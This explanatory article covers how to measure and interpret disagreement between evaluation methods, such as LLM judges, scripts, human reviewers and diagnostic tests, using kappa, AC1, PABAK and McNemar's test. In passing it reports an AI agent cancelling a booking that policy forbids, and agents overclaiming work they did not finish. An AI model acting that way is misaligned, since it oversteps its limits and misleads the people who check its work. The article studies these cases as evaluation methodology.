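# Reporting and interpreting disagreement between evaluation methods applied to the same test cases

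## What does it mean for evaluation methods to disagree on the same cases?

An evaluation method is any procedure that takes a case, such as a model's answer, the record of an AI agent's run, or a tissue slide, and returns a verdict on it. Examples include a list of forbidden phrases, a script that compares an answer with a known correct one, a human reviewer, a laboratory test, and an LLM judge, which is a large language model instructed to reply "pass" or "fail". When several methods run on the same cases, they often return different verdicts, and the people who ran them then have to decide how to interpret the difference.

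*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a case in which a customer of a simulated airline asks an AI agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy forbids it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. A script that compared the final state of the database with the correct one failed this run, but an LLM judge that read the conversation passed it. A small rule that compares only whether the agent should have changed the database with whether it did also failed the run, and labeled the error "premature commitment".

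Disagreement between methods can affect practical decisions. Im's judge passed 92.3% of the runs that the database comparison failed, so a company that relied on the judge alone could release an agent that fails the database comparison in almost half its runs. In safety testing, the choice of evaluator can change which model appears more vulnerable. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, had eight automated evaluators decide which of 1,040 responses from two chat models under the same attack were harmful. OpenAI's moderation classifier rated 7.7% of Llama-3's responses harmful and 3.5% of Llama-2's. The HarmBench classifier rated 1.9% of Llama-3's responses harmful and 4.4% of Llama-2's, though that difference is not significant after correction for multiple tests. In medicine, disagreement can affect treatment, since a pathologist's estimate of how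 many tumour cells carry the protein PD-L1 helps determine which lung cancer patients receive the drug pembrolizumab (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026, *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*).

### The verdict table

The raw material for studying disagreement is a verdict table, with one row per case and one column per method. Suppose that methods A, B and C each judge the same ten answers:

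| Case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass |
| 6 | fail | fail | fail |
| 7 | fail | pass | pass |
| 8 | fail | pass | pass |
| 9 | pass | fail | pass |
| 10 | fail | fail | pass |

A method's pass rate is the share of cases in its column with the positive verdict, which may be "pass", "faithful" or "flagged as harmful", depending on the study. A passes 6 cases, B 7 and C 9.

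The pairwise disagreement count is the number of cases on which two methods differ, found by comparing their columns row by row. A and B differ on 3 cases, A and C on 3, and B and C on 2. Pass rates alone would have been misleading here, because A and B have the closest pass rates, one case apart, but B and C differ least often. A fails two cases that B passes and B fails one that A passes, so these differences partly cancel in the pass counts.

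Each row shows one case's vote pattern. A case is disputed when the methods do not all give it the same verdict, so the 4 disputed cases are 7, 8, 9 and 10. The only safe way to get that total is to count rows, because adding up the pairwise counts gives a different number.

Real tables are larger but work the same way. Wan and colleagues' table has a row for each of 1,040 responses and a column for each of eight evaluators. All eight called 918 responses harmless and 10 harmful, and they disagreed on the other 112. Those 112 are only 11% of the cases, but they include 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator had labelled as successful attacks. In Im's table of 2,160 agent runs, the database comparison, the judge and the small rule all passed 52.6% of runs and all failed 2.7%, so they disagreed on the remaining 44.7%. Nearly all of these disputed runs were ones that only the database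 comparison failed (23.0% of all runs) or only the judge passed (20.1%).

### Why the cases have to be the same

Figures from two studies can differ for many reasons. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) gives an example from research on whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges the hints that influenced its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges such hints 39% of the time. For the same model, Young got 94.8% with a pipeline of keyword patterns backed up by a panel of three language models, and 74.8% with a single LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.

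The difference between 39% and either of Young's figures is hard to interpret because the evaluation prompt, the model version and the classifier all changed at once. The 20-point difference between Young's own figures, 94.8% and 74.8%, comes from the methods, because Young applied both to the same 1,193 reasoning traces. Across all 10,276 traces from twelve models, the keyword patterns alone gave 74.4%, the pipeline 82.6% and the judge 69.7%. The methods also ranked the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline and seventh under the judge.

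Medical statisticians distinguish between direct and indirect comparisons of tests. An indirect comparison uses separate studies of each test, and *Meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies in mental health* warns that differences between the patients and between the studies can then confound the difference in accuracy. A paired design, which gives each participant two or more of the tests, avoids most of this confounding, but readers benefit only if the study reports the paired results. In *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Vali, Yang and colleagues (2020) examined 100 studies that compared tests and found that 90 used a paired design. Only 9 of the 90 included a table of the tests' joint results on the same patients. The others may report each test's overall accuracy, but readers can't see how often the tests disagreed.

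A judge model with a new prompt is a new method, even when the cases are the same, and needs its own column in the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve prompts with one judge model, and the share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Much of this variation came from surface rewording of prompts that were meant to be equivalent.

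An agreement rate measured on one set of cases may not hold on another. When two methods judge the same cases, each difference in verdict comes from the methods, but the number of differences still depends on the choice of cases. Young's pipeline and judge gave the same verdict on 73% of traces overall, but the rate ranged from 50.9% to 82.3% depending on the kind of hint in the question. The 73% figure therefore describes the two methods on that particular mixture of cases.

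### Agreement, reliability and validity

People who look at a verdict table tend to confuse three questions. Agreement is whether the methods give the same verdict on a case, reliability is whether each method gives the same verdict when rerun on that case, and validity is whether a verdict is correct. The table is enough to assess agreement, but reliability requires a second run of each method, and validity requires a reference standard, meaning a verdict that the study treats as correct.

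In Im's study, an LLM judge called twice on every run gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database comparison on 56.2% of runs. Both figures are raw shares; kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, would be lower. The judge's verdicts varied so little between calls that noise can explain hardly any of its disagreement with the database comparison. We can't tell from these figures which method is right.

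Self-agreement can be measured for human raters too. Bänfer and colleagues trained pathologists to score PD-L1, and had some of them score fifteen slides again the next day under new identifiers. The two readings fell on the same side of the 1% cutoff in 95.9% of assessments, and on the same side of the 50% cutoff in 91.4%. A fixed rule such as Im's always agrees with itself. An LLM judge's self-agreement depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, the chosen temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeat runs, depending on the judge. Lowering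 the temperature can raise a judge's self-agreement, but does not by itself make its verdicts more accurate.

A method's reliability sets a lower limit on its error rate. If two runs of a method give opposite verdicts on a case that has one right answer, one of the runs is wrong. A method whose two runs match on a share *s* of cases must therefore have an average error rate of at least (1 − *s*)/2. For Im's judge, this minimum is 0.9%, but the actual error rate may be much higher. When Im compared the judge with human labels on whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly, the judge was wrong on an estimated 42% of runs.

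Norman and colleagues measured consistency and bias separately in many judges that picked the better of two answers. They showed each pair in both orders and recorded how far a judge favoured one position. Qwen 3 8B picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 62%, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Yet both had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95. A judge that always chose the first answer, for example, would repeat itself perfectly but be useless. Averaging many runs of a biased judge does not help, because "replication sharpens a biased estimate" (*LLM Judges as Raters*).

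Agreement between methods does not prove that they are correct either. The US Food and Drug Administration notes in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." In the ten-case table, all three methods pass case 3, but the answer could still be bad. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two LLM judges from different developers agreed with each other at a rate above 0.7 on every quality dimension of a set of AI-written literature reviews, including dimensions on which they matched the experts poorly. The paper's explanation is that both judges favor surface polish.

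Assessing validity therefore requires a reference standard. The FDA guidance describes this as the "best available method" for establishing whether a condition is present, and adds that opinion and practice in the medical community determine which method that is. The reference standard often consists of more verdicts, such as expert diagnoses. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists diagnosed the same 792 skin lesions. All eight agreed on 424 of them (53.5%), and the study used the majority's diagnosis for another 296. The resulting reference standard is reasonable, but for the remaining 72 lesions, which had no majority, it is the opinion of the most experienced pathologist.

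The same mixture can make terms misleading. Bänfer and colleagues report an "inter-reader" agreement of 87.3% at the 50% cutoff, but they compared each pathologist with a consensus score from three experts, not with one another. The figure is therefore closer to a measure of validity, and it is only as good as the consensus. On one slide, the experts put the share of stained cells at 60%, while the trainees averaged 44.6% and nearly half of them placed it below the cutoff. The calculation counts all of those below-cutoff scores as errors.

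In evaluations of AI agents, the human reference can be less reliable than the methods it is supposed to check. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), an LLM judge that regraded the same runs gave the same verdict 98.8% of the time, and it agreed with a human reviewer 82.0% of the time. Two human reviewers who read the same runs agreed with each other only 73.9% of the time, so a single reviewer's verdict would be a poor reference standard there.

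Validity also depends on the property being judged. Im had two people label 120 runs separately for whether the agent handled the request correctly and whether it followed the airline's or shop's policy. After weighting to represent all 2,160 runs, the database comparison matched the settled human labels on 81.8% of runs for correct handling and 65.3% for policy, where answering "compliant" every time would have scored 68.8%. The annotators also had trouble judging policy, giving the same verdict on 74.2% of the runs after they had met to align their criteria and done a fresh round of labelling.

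## How should agreement between two methods be measured?

For any two methods, the verdict table reduces to four counts. In the ten-case example, methods A and B both pass cases 1 to 5, only A passes case 9, only B passes cases 7 and 8, and both fail cases 6 and 10. Statisticians arrange such counts in a two-by-two table and label its cells a, b, c and d:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | a = 5 | b = 1 |
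| A fails | c = 2 | d = 2 |

The pairwise disagreement count is b + c, which is 3. Raw agreement is the share of cases in the other two cells:

raw agreement = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) = 7/10 = 70%

Raw agreement is easy to understand and useful in practice, because it measures how often a team would have got the same verdict from B as from A. Its weakness is that it adds a to d and b to c. Two methods can reach 70% by agreeing on both good and bad answers or by agreeing only on the good ones, and the figure is the same whether the disputed cases all go one way or split evenly.

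### Positive and negative agreement

Two tables in the FDA's 2007 guidance show how much a single number can leave out. Each compares a new diagnostic test, here called X or Y, with an established test that is not a reference standard.

| | Both positive (a) | Only new test positive (b) | Only established test positive (c) | Both negative (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test X | 40 | 1 | 19 | 512 |
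| Test Y | 40 | 19 | 1 | 512 |

Raw agreement with the established test is 552/572, or 96.5%, for both X and Y. (The guidance misprints the fraction as 532/572 in one place.) But X is negative for 19 of the 59 people whom the established test finds positive, and Y is negative for only 1 of 41. The FDA discourages developers from relying on an overall measure alone, and recommends a pair of figures:

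positive percent agreement = a / (a + c), which is 67.8% for X and 97.6% for Y

negative percent agreement = d / (b + d), which is 99.8% for X and 96.4% for Y

Positive percent agreement is the share of the established test's positives that the new test also finds positive, and negative percent agreement is the corresponding share of negatives. When the new test is compared with a reference standard instead, the same calculations give sensitivity (the share of people with the condition who test positive) and specificity (the share of people without it who test negative). The FDA reserves those two terms for that case because an established test can be wrong, and a better test will then disagree with it.

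Positive agreement depends on which method supplies the denominator. X is positive for 41 people, and the established test is also positive for 40 of them. The established test's positive agreement with X is therefore 97.6%, while X's positive agreement with the established test is 67.8%. In the ten-case example, A passes 5 of the 7 cases that B passes (71%), and B passes 5 of the 6 that A passes (83%). A statement such as "the judge and the reviewers have 68% positive agreement" is ambiguous unless the writer names the method in the denominator.

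de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, recommend a version that does not depend on the roles. Positive specific agreement is 2a / (2a + b + c), and negative specific agreement is 2d / (2d + b + c). Their example has two rheumatologists deciding whether X-rays of 46 patients show worsening joint damage. The rheumatologists agree on 33 patients with progression and 5 without, and differ on 8. Raw agreement is 82.6%, positive specific agreement is 89.2%, and negative specific agreement is 55.6%. So if one rheumatologist sees no progression, the chance that the other agrees is only a little better than even, which the 82.6% conceals.

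Specific agreement suits two raters of equal standing, such as two human reviewers. It is less useful when one method is the benchmark, because it averages b and c. For example, positive specific agreement is 80% for both X and Y, although X calls far fewer people positive than the established test does and Y calls far more.

### Kappa and agreement by chance

Two methods that passed cases at random would still agree on some of them. A passes 60% of cases and B passes 70%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of cases and both would fail 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so they would agree on 54%. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed measuring how far the observed agreement exceeds this expected agreement, as a share of the most by which it could:

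kappa = (raw agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

Kappa is 1 when the methods always agree, 0 when they agree as often as independent methods with the same pass rates would, and negative when they agree less often than that. Other coefficients extend the idea to three or more methods and to graded scores.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) expresses kappa in terms of the pairwise disagreement count, as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. A and B differ on 30% of cases and would differ on 46% if they were independent, so kappa is again 1 − 0.30/0.46 = 0.35. A and C also differ on 30% of cases, but because C passes 90%, they would differ on only 42% if they were independent, and kappa is 0.29. Pairs with equal disagreement counts can therefore have different kappas, entirely because of their pass rates.

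The same paper compares a judge's verdicts before and after a rewrite of the judge's safety policy, and gives another reason not to use kappa as its main figure. Kappa does not separate changes caused by the rewrite from changes between identical runs, so an inconsistent judge can have a low kappa even if the rewrite has little effect. Kappa between two different methods has the same problem, since inconsistency in either one lowers it.

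Norman and colleagues use kappa as their main measure of agreement and call the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". The gap can be large. Young's pipeline and LLM judge had a raw agreement of 73%, but independent methods with the same pass rates would agree on about 63% of traces, so kappa is roughly 0.27.

Kappa, however, has the same main defect as raw agreement. Swapping b and c does not change its value, so X and Y in the FDA's example have the same kappa, 0.78, as well as the same raw agreement. *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output* (Biswas, 2016) compares two other tests against a reference standard. One has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 82%, and the other has 99% and 68%. When 20% of people have the condition, kappa is 0.45 for both tests, although the first misses 30% of the people who have it and the second misses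 1%.

### Prevalence changes every measure

Prevalence is the share of cases that truly have the property in question, such as a disease or an unsafe answer. The FDA's guidance works through an example with 220 people, of whom 51 (23.2%) have the condition. The new test and the established test agree on 88.2% of the people with the condition and 98.2% of those without it. The example then multiplies the people without the condition by four and keeps both tests exactly as they were. Prevalence falls to 7%, and the measures move as follows, with kappa calculated from the guidance's counts:

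| | Prevalence 23.2% | Prevalence 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 40 | 43 |
| Only new test positive | 5 | 5 |
| Only established test positive | 4 | 13 |
| Both negative | 171 | 666 |
| Raw agreement | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Positive percent agreement | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| Negative percent agreement | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| Kappa | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Positive agreement falls because the established test sometimes gives healthy people a positive result, and the larger group has more healthy people. Only 4 of the established test's 44 positives were healthy in the original group, but 16 of its 56 are healthy in the larger one, and the new test gives most of those 16 a negative result. Raw agreement rises because the tests agree most often on healthy people. A reader who saw only raw agreement would conclude that the tests had become more similar, while kappa or positive agreement would lead to the opposite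 conclusion.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) constructs sets of 100 AI-written medical notes in which clinicians and an AI judge each decide whether the note preserves an instruction to seek emergency care. The judge misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, so its raw agreement with the clinicians is 90% regardless of how many notes are unsafe. Its sensitivity is 90% if 50 notes are unsafe, because it has caught 45 of them, but 0% if only five are unsafe, because it has missed them all.

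Safety evaluation often resembles the version with five unsafe notes, because serious failures are usually rare. If 5% of cases are bad, a judge that never flags anything will agree with a perfect reviewer on the other 95%.

Kappa is more sensitive than raw agreement to failure on the rare class, but it also varies with prevalence when a method's sensitivity and specificity are constant. Biswas calculated that a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% has a kappa of 0.40 at a prevalence of 10%, 0.71 at 60%, and 0.53 at 90%. Two studies of the same judge can therefore report quite different kappas because one benchmark contains more bad answers than the other.

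### The limits that pass rates set

If method A passes 60% of cases and method C passes 90%, they must disagree on at least 30% of cases. The difference between two pass rates is (b − c) / N, where N is the number of cases, b is the number that only the first method passes, and c is the number that only the second passes. The disagreement rate is (b + c) / N, which can't be smaller than that difference. So raw agreement cannot exceed 1 minus the gap between the pass rates.

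In the ten-case table, A and C have a kappa of 0.29, the highest their pass rates allow. C passes every case that A passes and three more, so their pass rates differ by 30 points and their raw agreement is 70%. A team that saw only the kappa might think the two methods had little in common, when they may rank the ten answers identically and differ only in how strict they are.

The ceiling also lets readers recover a missing table from published figures. The pass rates of Young's pipeline and judge differ by 12.9 points, so their agreement could not have been above 87.1%. It was 73%, so they disagreed on 27% of traces. Since b + c is 27% and b − c is 12.9%, the pipeline alone gave the positive verdict on about 20% of traces and the judge alone on about 7%. The judge is stricter overall, but that doesn't explain the 7% of traces that only the judge passed.

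Pass rates also limit how low raw agreement can be. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, point out that two raters who each give a positive verdict on 15% of cases can differ on at most 30% of them, so they must agree on at least 70%. If two methods each pass 90% of cases, they must agree on at least 80%. A raw agreement of 80% is therefore the worst possible result at those pass rates, although it would be fairly good if each method passed half the cases.

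Kappa can be higher for two raters whose pass rates differ more, even when raw agreement is the same. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare tables with 60% raw agreement. When the raters pass 60% and 70% of cases, kappa is 0.13. When they pass 60% and 30%, kappa is 0.26, because raters with such different pass rates would agree less often by chance. Reports of kappa should therefore include both pass rates.

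### Labels for kappa

Many papers describe kappa values with labels such as "moderate" or "substantial". The labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls values below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified the same patients for multiple sclerosis. They did not base the cut-offs on the consequences of disagreement or on data from other raters.

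The labels are arbitrary, and because kappa depends on prevalence, the same test can get different labels in different populations. For example, Biswas's test, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, has "fair" agreement with the reference standard at a prevalence of 10% and "substantial" agreement at 60%. The labels also don't reflect the consequences of disagreement. X has a kappa of 0.78, which counts as "substantial", but it gives a negative result to almost a third of the people who test positive on the established test.

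### Alternatives to kappa

When nearly all verdicts are the same, kappa can be close to zero even though the methods almost always agree. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two people checked 100 edited descriptions of moral conflicts. One rater said all 100 edits had changed the intended feature, and the other said 98 had. They agreed on 98% of items, but kappa was 0.00. Both raters said the core conflict had survived every edit, which leaves kappa undefined because its formula then divides zero by zero.

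Kappa is also unstable in such data, where the placement of a single rejection can change it considerably. The same raters judged whether each edited text was coherent and whether it passed overall. On both questions, one rater rejected 1 item and the other rejected 5. For coherence, they rejected one item in common, so raw agreement was 96% and kappa was 0.32. For the overall verdict, they rejected none in common, so raw agreement was 94% and kappa was −0.02.

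The simplest alternative is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which sets expected agreement to one half regardless of the pass rates. This reduces the formula to 2 × raw agreement − 1. PABAK doesn't drop sharply when verdicts are skewed, but it contains no information that raw agreement lacks. PABAK is 0.93 for both X and Y. Byrt and colleagues, who proposed it, recommended that researchers also report how skewed the verdicts are and how far the two raters' pass rates differ, but Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often omit these figures.

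The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a more elaborate coefficient, AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different correction for chance:

AC1 = (raw agreement − e) / (1 − e), where e = 2π(1 − π) and π is the average of the two pass rates

Gwet assumes that raters are sure of their verdict on some cases and guess on others, with either verdict equally likely. If at least one of them guesses, they agree by luck half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it as 4π(1 − π), where π is the share of verdicts that are positive. The estimate is 1 when half the verdicts are positive and 0 when all verdicts are the same. Half of this estimate is e, the agreement expected by chance. For A and B, π is 0.65, e is 0.455 and AC1 is 0.45, compared with a kappa of 0.35.

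Supporters of AC1 value its stability. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-authored, found several disorders for which a pair of raters had a kappa of 0 and an AC1 between 0.86 and 0.89. AC1 stayed close to raw agreement, while kappa varied with the prevalence of each disorder. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) recommends AC1 over kappa whenever one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of LLM judges, omits kappa from its main results because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and uses raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead.

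Vach and Gerke regard the complaints about kappa as exaggerated, because they think any sensible measure of agreement has to depend on prevalence. They show that e is also the rate at which two independent raters with pass rate π would *disagree*, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. At a fixed raw agreement, kappa falls as the pass rates move away from one half, because chance agreement becomes more likely, but AC1 rises. If two raters each pass 90% of cases and never fail the same one, they agree on 80% of cases, the lowest rate possible at those pass rates, yet AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. AC1 can come close to 1 even when the raters' verdicts are statistically independent.

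Kappa and AC1 also respond to prevalence in opposite directions in real data. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compares four AI systems that read companies' annual filings for debt terms. A change in the rule for which documents count moved the share of positive filings closer to one half. Kappa rose in all six pairs of systems, by 0.008 to 0.016, and AC1 fell in all six, by 0.004 to 0.009. They moved in opposite directions only because they correct for chance differently. The changes are small, but a team that wanted to show an improvement could have done so by choosing to report kappa.

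The clinical notes of Abou Mrad and colleagues make a good test of the two positions. Besides the judge with five misses and five false alarms, they constructed a pair of judges that each agree with the clinicians on 95 notes out of 100, five of which are unsafe. One judge flags nothing. The other catches all five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms. The coefficients below follow from the counts:

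| | Raw agreement | Sensitivity | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five misses, five false alarms, 50 notes unsafe | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five misses, five false alarms, 5 notes unsafe | 90% | 0% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Judge that flags nothing, 5 notes unsafe | 95% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Judge that catches all five, 5 notes unsafe | 95% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

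AC1 is slightly higher for the judge that flags nothing than for the judge that catches every unsafe note, and it rises from 0.80 to 0.89 as sensitivity drops from 90% to 0%. Kappa ranks the judges sensibly. Shankar and Bangdiwala study a table with exactly the counts in the second row and consider it a strength of AC1 that it stays near the raw agreement of 90%. They prefer a related measure, the B-statistic, which is 0.895 on the same counts. But a measure that stays near 90% on these counts is a poor choice for detecting rare failures.

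Gwet's coin-flipping model helps explain the result because it assumes that raters with lopsided verdicts rarely guess. That may be reasonable for two clinicians who both find few cases of a rare disorder, but an LLM judge that passes almost everything could be failing to detect problems.

Kappa is still not a good summary of the moral-conflict ratings. Its value of 0.00 means the ratings contain no evidence that the two raters can pick out the same bad edits, but they also contain hardly any evidence against it, since only two items received a "no" from anyone. A different coefficient can't supply the missing information. It is better to collect more of the rare cases and report agreement on them separately.

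Much of the argument over which measure to use disappears once the question is clear. de Vet and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative measures by analogy with weighing. A scale with an error of half a kilogram is fine for adults, who range from about 50 to over 100 kilograms, but useless for newborn babies, whose weights differ less from one another. Raw and specific agreement are absolute measures, like the error in kilograms. Kappa is a relative measure, like that error compared with the variation in weight among the people being weighed. To estimate how likely a second reviewer is to confirm a verdict, a study needs specific agreement. Kappa is more relevant to whether two methods separate good cases from bad ones in a particular collection. The Landis and Koch labels apply at most to kappa. Vach and Gerke and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological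 studies* (2025) both warn against using them for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa.

### McNemar's test

Researchers with a two-by-two table often run McNemar's test, and often misread the result. The test uses only the disputed cases:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two methods have the same underlying pass rate, b and c should differ only by chance, and the statistic will exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. A larger value is evidence that one method passes more cases than the other. The test does not measure how often the methods disagree.

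Suppose that two methods judge 2,000 cases and disagree on half of them, with each passing 500 cases that the other fails. McNemar's statistic is then 0² / 1,000 = 0, the smallest value possible, so a non-significant result does not show that the methods are interchangeable. Biswas gives a more extreme example in which the methods disagree on all 37 cases (b = 19, c = 18) and the p-value is 1.

The opposite mistake is to read a significant result as serious disagreement. In Biswas's other example, the methods agree on 6,500 of 6,535 cases, or 99.5%, and the disputed cases split 30 to 5. The statistic is about 18, or 16 with the small-sample correction that Biswas uses, so the difference in pass rates is highly significant even though it is only 0.4 percentage points.

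A non-significant result does not prove that the pass rates are equal either, because the test may have had too few disputed cases to detect a difference. A confidence interval for the gap between the rates, (b − c) / N, is more informative. In the example with 500 disputed cases on each side, the interval runs from about −3 to +3 points. This is good evidence that the pass rates are close, but it is not evidence that the methods pass the same cases.

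McNemar's test is well suited to checking whether one method is stricter than another about calling a case positive. X and the established test disagreed on 20 cases. X alone was positive in 1 of them and the established test alone in 19, which gives a statistic of 16.2, so X is the stricter method. Biswas notes that where a reference standard exists, researchers can also use the test to compare two methods' sensitivities, by applying it only to cases that truly have the condition, and their specificities, by applying it only to cases that do not.

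### Repeated runs of the same task

Ordinary confidence intervals for agreement assume that every row of the verdict table is an independent case. The FDA's guidance states that its calculations assume no patient contributes more than one sample. Under that assumption, the 95% intervals for the group of 220 people are 78.8% to 96.4% for positive agreement and 93.5% to 98.8% for negative agreement. The interval for negative agreement is narrower because the established test found 176 people negative and only 44 positive.

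Evaluations of AI agents often break the assumption that observations are independent. An evaluator may run an agent ten times on each of 100 tasks and enter 1,000 rows in the table. If an ambiguity in a task's instructions leads an LLM judge and a database check to different verdicts, they will probably differ on most of that task's ten runs, so those runs are closer to one independent observation than to ten.

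Suppose that two methods agree on 80% of 1,000 rows, which come from ten runs of each of 100 tasks. Treating the rows as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.5 points. If all ten runs of a task always gave the same result, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the interval would be about ±8 points. The correct width is usually between these two. A standard approximation divides the number of rows by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 rows are equivalent to about 182 independent ones, and the interval is about ±6 points. Adding tasks would then narrow the interval far more than adding runs, since even unlimited runs of the same 100 tasks would be equivalent to only 200 independent rows.

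McNemar's test has the same problem. Suppose the disputed rows split 50 to 20, but the 50 are ten runs each of five tasks and the 20 are ten runs each of two. The statistic is 12.9, which looks decisive, but the tasks split only 5 to 2, which could easily arise by chance.

A simple remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
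2. Keep all the runs of each task drawn, with both methods' verdicts on them.
3. Compute the measure on the resulting table.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling tasks gives confidence intervals for raw agreement, positive and negative agreement, kappa, AC1 and the gap in pass rates, and one set of resamples is enough for all of them. If several AI models attempted the same tasks, all the runs on a task should stay together when that task is drawn. Resampling individual rows would split up these runs and make the intervals too narrow.

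The bootstrap treats the 100 tasks as a sample from a larger population of similar tasks, which is usually what an evaluator wants to generalise to. An evaluator who only wants to know how much the result would change if the agent ran the same 100 tasks again should keep every task and resample the runs within it. The bootstrap over tasks is unreliable with only a handful of tasks, because so few can't show how much tasks vary.

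## Why do methods give different verdicts on the same case?

Two methods may disagree because one gives unstable verdicts, is stricter, or makes mistakes, because they measure different properties, or because many of the cases have no clear answer. Raw agreement and kappa don't separate these causes, which have different remedies. Each cause tends to leave a sign in the data, but the same sign can often have another explanation.

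| Cause | Typical sign | What else can produce the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable verdicts | A method contradicts itself when it judges the same case again | A change in the model or prompt between runs |
| Different strictness | Nearly all disputed cases go the same way | An unstable method compared with one that passes almost everything |
| Different constructs | Disagreement concentrates in certain kinds of case, and its direction may change from one kind to another | A method that makes mistakes on one kind of case |
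| Plain error | A careful reader can see that one verdict is wrong, or the verdict changes with an irrelevant detail | A mistake by the reader |
| Ambiguous cases | Experts also disagree | Experts who read carelessly or lack information |

### Instability and stable mistakes

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, and repeated every comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict, a share Yagubyan calls the flip rate. The median flip rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight questions with a rate above 20%. One question reached 56%, which is possible because a judge could also declare a tie. Yagubyan paired answers of similar quality and ran the judges at temperature 1, so these rates are probably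 higher than in most evaluations.

A more recent judge was much more consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined 774 runs in which an AI agent had not covered all the files it should have. Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times whether the agent in each run admitted this, didn't mention it or explicitly claimed otherwise. All eight verdicts matched on 705 runs (91.1%), and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Most of the remaining disagreement was between explicit overclaims and a neighbouring label.

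Two methods' flip rates limit how much of their disagreement can come from instability. Suppose two methods would always agree if each took a majority vote over many runs. Their single verdicts can then differ only when at least one departs from its own majority, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their flip rates. If a fixed rule, which never flips, disagreed with the overclaiming judge on 20% of runs, instability could account for at most about 2.3 of those 20 percentage points.

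Checking whether each method is stable has to come before interpreting the direction of disagreement, because an unstable method can look like a strict one. Suppose one method passes every case and another decides by tossing a coin. They disagree on about half the cases, and in every disagreement the coin-tossing method is the one that fails the case.

Consistent errors, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for answers in one position, also cause disagreement. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose each position about half the time. If both models judge the same pairs with the answers in the same order, some of their disagreements will come from the order alone. Swapping the answers will reveal this problem, but rerunning the judges in the same order won't.

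### Young's three classifiers

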